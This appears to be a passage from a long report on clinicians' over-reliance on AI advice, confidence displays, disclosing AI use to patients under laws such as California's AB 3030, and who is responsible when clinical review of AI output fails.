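These changes made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally also less likely to follow good advice. Only the warning improved people's ability to choose between the AI's answer and their own, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance. Guidance without an answer made people rely more on themselves, but they took significantly longer.

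Participants' confidence was also a poor guide, tending to rise more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had chosen correctly. A doctor's feeling that she has handled an AI's suggestion well may therefore be unreliable, although doctors working in their own field might judge themselves better than laypeople doing a bean-guessing task.

Training can tell people more than a warning can, but like a warning, it comes before the case. In the Lahore training trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians scored lower when given flawed AI advice, even after a 20-hour course.

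### Explanations that are quick to check

An explanation can help a clinician judge a particular output if she uses it to check the answer, but many people don't. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people treated the presence of explanations as a sign that the AI was competent, without weighing their content. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the displays they liked and trusted least. A hospital that picks the display its doctors prefer may therefore pick one that helps them less when the AI is wrong.

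Whether an explanation helps seems to depend partly on how much work it saves. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when they make it easier to verify an answer than to accept it blindly. For example, an AI scribe might link "metoprolol 50 mg" to the moment in the recording when the patient names the dose, so the doctor can check it in a few seconds. A link to a textbook chapter on metoprolol looks at least as authoritative, but she can't use it to check what this patient takes.

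*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between the person's answer and the AI's by 12%. This is encouraging, but the participants were not treating patients, and Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that evidence that only looks specific can do harm.

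Some ways of showing an AI's work may reduce distrust without reducing deference. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a version of a model that only reasoned with one that could also use outside tools in a way physicians could verify.

| | Model with tools | Model without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians distrusted a correct output | 4.6% | 52.9% |
| Physicians trusted an incorrect output | 23.9% | 27.4% |

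Tool use almost eliminated physicians' distrust of correct answers, but they trusted wrong answers nearly as often as before. The researchers inferred trust from how physicians ranked the outputs, which may differ from what they would do for a patient. A company could still use a result like this to claim that its product improves trust, but patients would benefit only if the product was usually right.

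### Traffic lights for AI advice

A confidence display shows the clinician an estimate of how likely an AI answer is to be right. Qazi and colleagues tested one in the follow-up to the Lahore training trial, with 72 physicians who had already trained in using AI. In results posted in June 2026, they report that physicians who saw the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

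The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations, and the other half also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The second was a traffic light with a numerical rating for each case.

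The trial's registry entry explains how Qazi and colleagues set the lights. They asked three models from different companies how confident they were in each recommendation and took the average:

- **Red:** average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual test accuracy, so the physician should look especially hard.
- **Orange:** average confidence was above that level but below 100%.
- **Green:** all three models were 100% confident.

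The design is cautious because the criteria for green are strict and the usual warning about AI errors stays on the screen even when they are met. The display also shows physicians where to focus, which a general warning can't do.

The two cues always appeared together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The 7.6 points are also an average over cases with good and bad advice, so they don't show whether physicians resisted more of the wrong recommendations, adopted more of the correct ones, or both.

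### When the light is wrong

A light can be green or orange for a wrong recommendation. This may happen less often in an experiment with planted errors than in a clinic, because another model may find those errors fairly easy to spot. A model's own mistakes could be harder to spot, particularly for models that learned from similar text. GPT-5.1, one of the three models that rated the recommendations, also generated ChatGPT's advice. If all three learned the same false claim about a disease, they will confidently approve a recommendation based on it.

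The effect on patients depends on how many errors aren't marked red and how much less carefully people check when the light isn't red. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Clinicians notice half of the errors without lights. With lights, they notice 90% of the errors marked red but only 20% of the others.

| Share of wrong recommendations marked red | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
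| No lights | 50 |
| 80% | 24 |
| 40% | 52 |

In this invented example, a good light halves the errors, while a poor one leads to slightly more errors than having no light. In both cases, most of the uncaught errors had a reassuring light beside them. Red lights on correct recommendations would also make clinicians reject more good advice.

The closest evidence comes from the CORA study, where apparent support from a citation worked much like a green light in a confidence display. That support was usually right and helped physicians correct their own mistakes, but when it was wrong, they kept only eight of 23 right answers. A hospital that wants to use confidence displays should find out how often its own tool shows errors in a reassuring color, and test clinicians on those cases.

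### Deciding before the AI does

A clinician who records her own answer first has something to compare with the AI's. Researchers also need that first answer to calculate adoption and resistance, so their experiments may change the behavior they measure. Clinicians who see the AI's answer immediately might adopt more of its correct advice and resist less of its wrong advice.

Committing to an answer might also make people reluctant to change it. Cabitza and colleagues call this self-anchoring bias and found it in most of their simulations. The German dermatologists may have had it too. But the physicians in the CORA study also answered first and still adopted nearly two thirds of the correct advice they needed. One plausible reason is that CORA gave them something to read, while the German AI gave only a position on a slider.

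Clinicians can take longer on a case when they answer before the AI does. In Everett and colleagues' trial, they spent an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding clinicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds. An extra 92 seconds per patient would add about half an hour to the day of a doctor who sees 20 patients, which is another reason to keep this approach for cases where a mistake could be serious.

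Some clinicians already work this way. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting melanoma, some experienced clinicians said they used AI only after making an initial decision, partly to protect their own skills. Some newer melanographers, whose job includes picking out suspicious moles for a dermatologist to review, said they did the opposite. They feared missing a melanoma and knew they regularly treated the AI as an expert guide. Asking them to answer first might help them learn, but a beginner who disagrees with the AI has less reason to trust her own answer, so she may also need an experienced colleague to look at the mole.

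## Telling patients that AI was used: the law and the effect on trust

A clinician who opens an AI draft knows that software wrote it and can decide how closely to read it, but the patient who gets the finished message may not know. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 16% of US adults say a doctor or other provider has used AI in their care, 37% say none has, and 46% are not sure.

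Some of the 37% are probably wrong, since 81% of US hospitals used some kind of AI in 2025. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares Pew's survey of 3,488 adults with an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians said they used AI in their practices, but the two figures are hard to compare. The physician figure includes 9% who weren't sure how their practice used AI, and a doctor who uses AI to look up research has not necessarily used it for any particular patient.

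### Notice, disclosure, consent and opting out

A hospital that promises to be open about AI could be offering patients any of four things.

| What the patient gets | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The organization says in general terms that it uses AI | A poster in the waiting room |
| Disclosure | Staff or software tell the patient that AI helped with this message, visit or scan | The line at the foot of UC San Diego Health's AI-drafted replies |
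| Consent | The clinician does not use the AI until the patient agrees | A doctor who asks before switching on an ambient scribe |
| Chance to opt out | The clinician uses the AI unless the patient refuses | The Mayo Clinic's recordings of nurses' conversations |

Telling patients that AI was used doesn't always give them a choice. When UC San Diego Health's patients read a reply, they learn that AI drafted it, which is too late to refuse. Consent doesn't always inform patients either. Someone who signs a general consent to treatment that includes a sentence about AI has formally consented, but may have no idea which tools the hospital uses or when.

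Opting out works best where the alternative is easy to provide. If a patient doesn't want an AI scribe used, the doctor can switch it off and type the notes. It is harder for a hospital to leave one inpatient out of a risk score that runs on everyone's records, and if the score works well, leaving her out might put her at risk.

Most Americans say they want more say over whether AI is used in their care, and disclosure alone would not give them that. A line at the foot of a message, for example, can tell patients that AI was used without giving them any choice about it. In Pew's survey, 53% said they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care. When asked, 63% said they wanted more say, and 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

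### Reasons to tell patients

Tiffani Bright, who co-directs an AI research center at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, argues for telling patients about AI mainly out of respect for them. "If you don't know it's there, you don't have an option," she says in Avery's *How AI Is Already Shaping Healthcare And What Black Patients Should Know*. Patients who don't know about a tool can't ask who made it, what data it was trained on or whether it works for people like them. Bright is particularly concerned about Black patients, because models trained on past records may repeat past unequal treatment.

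Pew found that Black adults were less likely than white adults to want to know about AI in a diagnosis (64% versus 86%), and more likely to be unsure. This makes it harder for anyone to claim to speak for what Black patients want, but Bright's argument doesn't depend on patients wanting to know, because a hospital can owe a patient information that she wouldn't have thought to ask for.

A more practical reason to tell patients is that they can catch some mistakes that clinicians miss. When the scribe at UC Davis listed a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's, the patient was probably the person most likely to notice, and she might read a note more carefully if she knew that software had drafted it. But this works mainly for facts about patients' own lives. A parent who receives a reassuring reply about a stomach bug is unlikely to realize that the reply overlooked diabetic ketoacidosis,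 even if it mentions AI.

UC San Diego Health's leaders gave reasons for disclosing AI use that had more to do with keeping patients' trust. According to Becker's Hospital Review, they thought patients might notice that AI-assisted replies differed from a clinician's usual style and question whether the replies were authentic. This was a sensible worry about the drafts of the time, but it gets weaker as models improve at imitating a particular doctor. Once patients can't tell the difference, a hospital needs a reason to disclose AI use other than the risk that patients will notice it.

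The same leaders called on professional bodies to write disclosure guidelines. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, has since issued ethics guidance. *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (epocrates, 2026) sums up the College's advice on disclosure as telling patients about AI "when it touches their care".

### Reasons not to tell them everything

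During a single hospital stay, AI could calculate a patient's risk score, mark up her scan, take notes at the bedside, summarize her chart for the next shift and write her discharge instructions. Five disclosures might teach her to skip them. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) cites the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that a bare disclosure will mean little to patients, while a full account of the technology and its risks may overwhelm them.

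Disclosure may also worry people without helping them. UC San Diego Health's committee raised this concern before it decided to disclose. A patient who reads that software generated part of her doctor's message can do little with that information, and it may leave her wondering how much thought the doctor gave the message.

It is also hard to explain why doctors should tell patients about AI but not about other software. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, point out that doctors don't usually tell patients about automatic ECG readers, simple risk calculators or UpToDate, an online medical reference, although all of these affect treatment. These tools can also cause harm, since false ECG readings have led doctors to prescribe unnecessary drugs.

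One possible answer is that patients see AI differently. US law on informed consent requires doctors to disclose whatever would be material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept care. Mello and colleagues cite surveys in which 60% of adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified. But patients who want to know about AI may still make the same decision about their care. For example, someone might like to know that an AI scribe is writing the note and still go ahead with the visit.

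Courts have had few chances to settle whether doctors must tell patients that AI was used. The law professor Sara Gerke says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that consent doctrine does not necessarily oblige doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases, though there are exceptions. The article suggests "proportionate transparency" as the fairest approach, which presumably means telling patients more when AI has more influence on their care.

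Another danger is that hospitals will disclose their use of a faulty tool instead of fixing it. A hospital that knows its chatbot gives unsafe advice about chest pain should withdraw the chatbot, however prominently it is labeled. A label might even help the hospital argue later that the patient had accepted the risk.

Health care leaders have not settled whether to tell patients when AI is used in their care. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) reports a September debate among Mass General Brigham's chief health information officer, the chief executive of K Health and a cardiologist from ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research.

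Patients' answers to Pew roughly follow the proportionate approach, although they set the bar for disclosure low.

| Use of AI | Provider should tell me | No need to tell me |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing medical scans | 81% | 10% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 11% |
| Taking notes during a visit | 72% | 18% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% |

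Telling a pollster that a clinic should disclose something takes little effort. Poll answers don't show how many people would read a notice about scheduling software, or whether they would pay less attention to a notice about their scan if they had already seen several other notices that day.

### What California's AB 3030 requires

No single federal law requires broad disclosure of AI in US health care (Knutsson, *AI disclosure in healthcare*), so the rules vary by state. In California, *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (California Legislature, 2024), usually called AB 3030, regulates AI-written messages to patients. It took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services Bill (AB 3030)*, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (August 2026) still treated it as existing law.

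A clinic can find out whether a message needs a disclaimer by asking four questions:

1. Is the sender a health facility, a clinic, a group practice or the office of a physician who works alone? A general chatbot that someone uses at home, such as ChatGPT, is outside the law.
2. Did generative AI produce a written or spoken message to the patient? A risk score that appears on a nurse's screen doesn't count.
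3. Is the message about the patient's health? Scheduling, billing and other clerical messages are exempt.
4. Has a licensed or certified health care provider "read and reviewed" it? If so, the clinic doesn't have to include anything.

If the answers to the first three questions are yes and the answer to the fourth is no, the message must include a disclaimer that it was generated by generative AI. The disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email, throughout a live chat or video, and at both the start and end of an audio message or call. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that the rule applies to every such message, even if the patient has received one before.

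The message must also contain clear instructions for contacting a person, who need not be a clinician. A draft from April 2024, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030* (2024), would have required instructions for reaching a health care provider, but the final law also accepts an employee or "other appropriate person". The law sets no deadline for a reply, so a patient who gets a worrying message on a Friday night could follow the instructions and reach an answering machine.

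Clinics and hospitals that break the law may face civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and could lose permits, according to Wrigley's *California AB 3030*. The state's medical boards handle violations by physicians. An early version of the bill would have protected clinicians from licensing discipline, but the committee objected that this would encourage the use of AI and make patients less safe.

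| Message | Does it need a disclaimer? |
|---|---|
| A clinic's chatbot answers a question about chest pain, and no clinician reads the answer | Yes |
| A doctor reads an AI draft about side effects, changes nothing and sends it | No |
| A doctor sends the same draft without reading it | Yes |
| An unlicensed assistant checks the draft and sends it | Yes |
| AI writes an appointment reminder | No |

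The law mostly does not affect ambient scribes. According to Morgan Lewis, it does not cover AI tools for recording notes, although patients can often read the finished notes in the portal.

### When review replaces disclosure

The committee that examined AB 3030 in April 2024 said that disclosure would let patients apply "an appropriate degree of skepticism" to instructions from their providers. At that stage, the bill would have required a label even on messages that a clinician had reviewed, saying that AI had generated them and a human had reviewed them. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* records that by late June the bill exempted such messages from disclosure altogether.

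There are good reasons to exempt messages that a clinician has read. If every message that AI had helped to write carried a label, patients would soon stop noticing it. The label is more informative if it appears only on messages that no clinician has read, since those are probably riskier. The exemption also gives hospitals that dislike the label a reason to have clinicians read the drafts.

But under the exemption, the patient depends entirely on the review. The law doesn't define "read and reviewed" or require a minimum review time, a comparison with the patient's record or proof that the review took place. Morgan Lewis takes the phrase to mean review before the message is sent, which is the sensible reading, but the exemption doesn't specify when the review must happen.

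A clinician can also read a draft carefully and still miss an error. Most physicians in the MedStar simulation missed each planted error. Had the patients been real and in California, the replies these physicians read and sent would have needed no disclaimer, even when the physician missed a possible blood clot or a child's diabetic emergency.

The exemption is just as hard to apply when the clinician doesn't read the draft. The clinic must then give the patient a disclaimer, but its software may record only that a doctor opened the draft and sent it. If staff at a California clinic checked only some drafts closely, as staff at the Romanian hospital did, the clinic might have to include disclaimers with some of the others, and it probably couldn't tell which ones.

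UC San Diego Health discloses more than California's AB 3030 requires. According to the disclosure it adds to AI-drafted replies, its clinicians review and edit every one, which would exempt them from the law. Becker's article on the health system's decision describes the law but leaves out this exemption, so a reader could easily conclude that UC San Diego had to disclose. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* is clearer for hospitals that want to do the minimum, because it describes the disclaimer as required only for clinical messages that no medical professional has reviewed.

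A later California bill, AB 1979, would require health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still use independent judgment when software informs a patient's care, according to the Board of Behavioral Sciences. A July 2026 amendment removed a stronger requirement that facilities ensure no clinical decision was based solely on the software's output. The remaining provision would protect a clinician's ability to disagree with the software, but it would not establish that she had considered whether to disagree. It would therefore do little to strengthen the review on which AB 3030's exemption depends.

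### Rules that apply even when a clinician reviews

Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires the company to tell patients about the AI even in Phase One, when a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. California's AB 3030 would let a clinic with the same degree of review send AI-written clinical messages without mentioning AI. However, Utah's rule comes from an agreement with one company, while AB 3030 covers providers across the state.

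Some countries reportedly give patients a say in the use of AI as well as information about it. Jacob Sosna, who heads the imaging division at Hadassah, a hospital in Jerusalem, said on a conference panel that patients in Switzerland must explicitly consent to AI tools in their care, that patients in France have a right to refuse them, and that Israel had no such rules yet (ynet, *קודם תפענחו לבד, ואז תפנו ל-AI*). He summarized the Swiss and French rules in one sentence, so they may well have conditions and exceptions that he didn't mention.

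If Sosna's summary is right, review can't replace disclosure in Switzerland, because a clinic has to raise the subject with patients before it uses the tool. In France, a right to refuse would also depend on somebody telling patients about the AI. Both approaches require more of hospitals than a disclaimer does. A radiology department would need another way to read the scans of patients who refused, and might have to tell them whether the alternative was slower or less accurate.

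In California, consent has come up mainly in psychotherapy. SB 903, another bill that the Board of Behavioral Sciences discusses, would let therapists use AI for some purposes with the client's consent. Consent makes more sense in therapy than for a risk score, because clients have unusually good reasons to care who hears what they say, and therapists can fairly easily work without the software.

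### How far patients trust AI in their care

Mello and colleagues cite a survey in which only about a third of Americans trusted health systems to use AI responsibly, and another in which 70% to 80% had low expectations that AI would improve important aspects of their care.

People are much more comfortable with AI in their health care when a doctor is involved. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports on a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 US adults. In the survey, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them, but only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review.

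| Share of patients who would be comfortable | Medical images | Decisions about medication |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides, and a doctor can override it | 53% | 49% |
| A doctor decides with some help from AI | 52% | 45% |
| AI decides with no doctor involved | 13% | 11% |

Patients were almost equally comfortable with an AI that decides with a doctor as backup and a doctor who decides with an AI's help, even though the doctor might look at only one case in fifty in the first arrangement and looks at every case in the second. Comfort with either arrangement was about 40 percentage points higher than with no doctor.

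Hospitals can therefore reassure many people by mentioning that a doctor can step in. Whether that reassurance is deserved depends on how often the doctor steps in when the AI is wrong, which the survey did not measure. Cigna's doctors could also overrule the company's matching program, but they signed its denials in batches.

In Gallup's separate survey of 1,007 clinicians, nearly nine in ten had used AI for work in the past year, but only one in five had any formal training in it. The clinicians also misjudged their patients' views on AI. Only 36% of doctors thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with AI making decisions that a doctor could override. Doctors who expect patients to object may be tempted not to mention AI.

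### An experiment on AI-drafted messages

Cavalier and colleagues tested how people responded to actual replies, some written by GPT-3.5, instead of asking them to imagine how they would feel about AI, as surveys do. In late 2023, they recruited 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University Health System in North Carolina.

Participants read up to three invented exchanges between a patient and a clinician. The exchanges concerned a refill request, a drug's side effects, and a possible cancer on a scan. Either physicians or the AI had written each reply. Whoever the real author was, the researchers told participants that it was AI, told them it was the clinician, or didn't say. Some participants therefore read an AI's reply labeled as the clinician's, or a physician's reply labeled as AI, which let the researchers separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

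| Replies | Share of ratings that were satisfied |
|---|---|
| AI wrote the reply | 85.0% |
| Physicians wrote the reply | 75.6% |
| Participants were told that AI wrote it | 78.0% |
| Participants were told that the clinician wrote it | 82.0% |
| Participants were told nothing | 81.0% |

Participants slightly preferred the AI's replies, which scored 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for making people feel cared for. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, which might explain part of the difference. If so, a doctor who trimmed a draft for accuracy could make patients like it less.

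The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with the clinician label, and by 0.09 compared with no label. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the label depended on who had really written the text, so the two effects can roughly be added together:

**honestly labeled AI reply − honestly labeled physician reply = 0.30 − 0.13 = 0.17 points**

On these figures, patients would have been slightly more satisfied with a clinic that used AI and told them so than with one whose physicians wrote everything themselves. Telling patients would have slightly reduced the benefit of the AI's text.

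The researchers had expected people to mind AI less in a refill request than in a message about cancer. They found no clear difference, though the study may have been too small to detect one.

The results may not carry over to a clinic today. The participants were reading about someone else's health, and they were older and better educated than the panel members who didn't respond. Many more people have used chatbots since 2023. The label also presented AI as the author, whereas a clinic would normally say that a clinician had edited the draft. Participants also ranked five disclosures, and the most popular one named the doctor as the writer and mentioned "automated tools" only as support.

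### Too much trust and too little

Cavalier and colleagues suggest that their results show no automation bias among patients, and perhaps the opposite bias. The experiment supports only the second claim. Two of the study's physicians had checked the AI's replies for accuracy, so the study did not test how participants would react to a dangerous mistake. Participants also rated only their satisfaction and never had to decide whether to follow the advice, and people who rate an accurate message lower because AI wrote it might still follow an inaccurate one.

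Surveys of how people use chatbots give some reason to worry that patients might rely on AI without consulting a professional. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* (2026) cites figures from KFF, a health policy research organization: 29% of patients used AI to find health information in June 2026, up from 17% two years earlier. In another KFF survey, 42% of those who used AI to learn about their health did not follow up with a professional. A survey of 1,250 insured adults found that 15% had acted on an AI's medical advice without consulting a doctor first.

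These figures don't prove over-trust. Someone who asks a chatbot how long to rest a sprained ankle, and follows the answer, has probably done nothing wrong. To measure over-trust, researchers must give people advice the researchers know is wrong and see who follows it. Bo and colleagues did this with members of the public, but not with medical questions.

Sosna told the ynet panel about a patient who trusted an AI too much even though she knew it was an AI. She had a brain CT scan at Hadassah late in the day and went home. In the hospital's portal, she saw that the software had marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel that can burst. Nobody answered when she phoned the hospital at that hour, so she rushed to another hospital's emergency room. The finding was a false alarm, but by then she believed she was on her way to having a catheter threaded into her brain.

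This patient had nearly full disclosure. She could see the AI's finding and knew where it came from, but she didn't know how often the software raises false alarms or whether a radiologist agreed. A disclaimer saying "generated by AI" would have added nothing. A phone number that somebody answered might have saved her the trip, which is a reason to take AB 3030's contact instructions as seriously as its disclaimer. The law might not have helped her, though, because it covers only generative AI and the software that marked her scan may not have been generative.

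Like any general warning, a label that is the same on every message can't show a patient which messages to doubt. It may lead a patient who already distrusts AI to ignore a correct instruction to go to the emergency room, and it may have no effect on one who asks ChatGPT about her health every week.

### Is lower satisfaction a harm?

Cavalier and colleagues argue that hospitals should tell patients when AI was used, even though the Duke results showed that labels made patients less happy with the same words. They say that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that hiding it would worsen the existing imbalance of power between patients and clinicians.

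Participants in the study rated messages about the same whether they were told that the clinician had written them or told nothing. The researchers suggest that people may assume a human wrote a message unless they are told otherwise. If so, a clinic that uses AI to write messages without telling patients leaves many of them believing that a human wrote the messages, and part of their satisfaction depends on that false belief.

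For those patients, a lower rating is arguably better informed. A doctor's message tells the patient what to do, but it can also be a sign that the doctor has thought about her. People would value a condolence letter from a friend less if they learned that an assistant had written it for the friend to sign, and they wouldn't be misjudging the words. Some of the 0.13-point difference may instead come from a dislike of software unrelated to the quality of the message or the doctor's attention, but the experiment can't show how much.

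The fall in satisfaction would be harmful if it led people to ignore good advice or stop writing to their doctors about symptoms, but a small change in a satisfaction score is weak evidence of either. It also can't show whether the label does any good, because participants had no errors to catch. A better experiment would send patients a mixture of right and wrong replies, with and without a label, and measure how often they followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. If labeled replies led patients to reject more wrong advice while still following correct advice as often, patients would be applying the skepticism that the California committee had in mind. But if they followed correct advice less often by a similar amount, the labels would mostly be making them distrust advice whether or not it was correct.

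The known effect of disclosure on satisfaction is small. Satisfaction was 78% with the AI label and 81% with no label. TechTarget's *Health IT pros talk AI transparency in the patient experience* quotes one specialist as saying that disclosing ambient scribes is not hard, and that providers report an "almost universally positive" response. Patients who dislike the idea may not tell their doctor, so the true response is probably more mixed. But UC San Diego Health's leaders thought that staying silent could damage trust if patients found out later. That might reduce satisfaction by more than the three-point difference seen with the label.

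## Who is responsible when review fails

A patient who learns that AI drafted her doctor's message may want to know who is responsible if it is wrong. Hospitals and professional bodies usually say the clinician is. AMIA's diagram of the roles people can play in overseeing AI is titled *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*. The title applies both to AI whose output a person approves and to AI that acts without human review, so a human can apparently be responsible for an output that nobody has seen.

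### One harmful message, three kinds of responsibility

Suppose one of the faulty drafts from the MedStar simulation had gone to a real family. A parent reads that their child has a stomach bug and waits a day, and the child ends up in intensive care with diabetic ketoacidosis. "Who is responsible?" could then mean at least three things.

**Causal responsibility** belongs to everyone whose actions or omissions contributed to the harm. The vendor's model wrote the reply, the doctor sent it, and the hospital chose the tool and set the doctor's workload. If any of them had acted differently, the child might have been treated in time.

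**Legal responsibility** belongs to whoever a court or licensing board can hold to account. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal panel chaired by a senior judge, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. The family would therefore have to bring a claim there against a person or an organization, not the software.

Moral responsibility depends on what each party knew and could reasonably have done. A doctor who sent the draft without opening the parent's message deserves more blame than one who read both carefully but missed the danger. A hospital that knew the tool missed emergencies and kept using it may deserve more blame than either doctor.

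The power to prevent an error is different from all three, and in this case several parties had some of it.

| Party | What it could have done beforehand |
|---|---|
| Vendor | Tested the model on messages that describe emergencies, and told hospitals how often it missed them |
| Hospital | Kept messages about urgent symptoms away from the tool, and given doctors enough time to read |
| Doctor | Thought about the child's symptoms before accepting the draft's explanation |

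*AI liability*, a January 2026 opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, proposes dividing accountability roughly as follows. Developers would be responsible for a tool's design, data and advertised performance, and health systems for choosing it, testing it locally and training staff. Clinicians would be responsible for using it appropriately and checking its output in proportion to the risk.

A clinician can be accountable for an error without having much power to prevent it. For example, a doctor who has no time to assess an AI draft still has to sign it. Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes an argument by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that a clinician needs four things to oversee AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene.

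### A comfort to patients and a warning to clinicians

Patients and clinicians can reasonably interpret "the clinician remains responsible" very differently. A patient may conclude that a qualified person has looked carefully at her case, because carelessness would get that person into trouble. A clinician may conclude that if the software makes a mistake and she misses it, the complaint will be against her.

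Patients and clinicians can't learn how often an AI tool is wrong, or whether the clinician had time to check it, from a statement of who is responsible. The statement settles who faces the consequences of an error, but this makes errors less likely only if the prospect of those consequences leads someone to prevent errors.

*AI in the NHS must support doctors* (Nazem, 2026) describes research by MDDUS, which defends doctors against claims and complaints. In that research, British doctors broadly supported AI but were concerned that poorly implemented tools could leave them responsible for errors in AI output.

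### The thyroid nodule

In *Clinician in the loop*, published in the BMJ in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. They begin with a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what she judges to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

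If the doctor accepts the AI's flag for possible cancer, the patient may have unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to reassure the patient and document why she is not ordering a biopsy. If the AI turns out to be right, the patient's cancer treatment will have been delayed and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. They argue that this relies on doctors who are already short of time and attention to catch errors in systems whose workings they can't see. Doctors then become the final guarantors of products they didn't design.

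Overriding the AI may be legally riskier for a doctor than accepting its flags. Suppose it flags 100 nodules that she considers benign, and five are cancers. Overriding every flag would delay five diagnoses, and accepting every flag would send 95 patients for a biopsy they didn't need. The five patients with cancer would have serious grounds for complaint, with the AI's warning in their files, while few of the 95 would sue over a biopsy that came back clear. A doctor who feared a lawsuit might therefore accept every flag, even though her own judgment was right 95 times out of 100, and her review would then protect nobody from the tool's false alarms.

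US malpractice law may partly protect her. HealthExec summarized an earlier JAMA analysis by Price and colleagues, who found that doctors run a heightened legal risk if a patient is harmed after they reject an AI's recommendation of established care or follow its recommendation of nonstandard care. In both cases the risk comes from departing from usual care, whatever the AI advised.

If usual care for a nodule that looks like a benign cyst is to leave it alone, the doctor in the BMJ's example has a better defense than the example suggests. She would still have to show that it was reasonable to judge the nodule a benign cyst when the software did not identify it as one. And if doctors always choose the legally safer course, patients will lose the AI's help in cases where it is right to depart from usual care.

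### The expectation of knowing when to override

*Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (McCombs School of Business, 2025) describes a 2025 JAMA Health Forum article by Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers. They predict that liability will depend on whom society considers at fault, and that doctors will be unrealistically expected to know when to trust AI and when to override it. They cite research in which people consistently considered physicians more liable than health care organizations, vendors or regulators when AI contributed to a bad outcome.

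Doctors can fail to meet this expectation by following bad advice or ignoring good advice, and they often have little to help them tell the two apart. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* quotes a typical complaint from doctors about AI: "Sometimes it's right and sometimes it's wrong, and I don't know when or why." Myers calls the resulting burden "almost superhuman." He and his colleagues expect it to cause burnout and more errors, but they did not measure either.

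They want health care organizations to take over part of the work. A hospital could give doctors checklists for evaluating AI output, track what happened to patients afterward, and tell doctors where a tool had helped or failed. Doctors could also practice using the tool in simulations, where mistakes harm nobody.

Hospitals already divide responsibility for laboratory tests between the laboratory and the doctor. The laboratory is responsible for running a potassium test properly. The doctor who receives the result doesn't repeat the measurement, but she is expected to notice if the result makes no sense for the patient. This is fair because each party is responsible for work it can check. A doctor who uses an AI tool could have a similar arrangement if someone else monitored the tool's error rate.

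### What regulators and professional bodies hold

*Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* sets out the position of the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK. The council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. It also expects developers, employers and doctors who helped create, test or update a tool to remain responsible for that work once the tool is in use.

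That division is sensible, but the council can enforce only part of it. It regulates doctors and two related professions, while another agency, the MHRA, approves medical devices. The council can take action against a doctor who ignored an obvious error, but not against a software company that failed to test its product.

The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) states that doctors remain responsible for all their clinical decisions and should check the accuracy of AI output "as far as is reasonably practicable" before using it in a patient's care or adding it to the record. This wording allows for the limits on a doctor's time but leaves open how much checking a doctor with 50 messages could reasonably do.

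Under the New Zealand guidance, doctors should also record when AI influences a clinical decision, and give their reasons if rejecting a recommendation has significant implications for the patient. Those reasons could protect a doctor who was right to disagree. But a doctor who accepts a recommendation within usual practice only needs to note that she used AI, so agreeing takes less writing. The same imbalance appears in the thyroid example.

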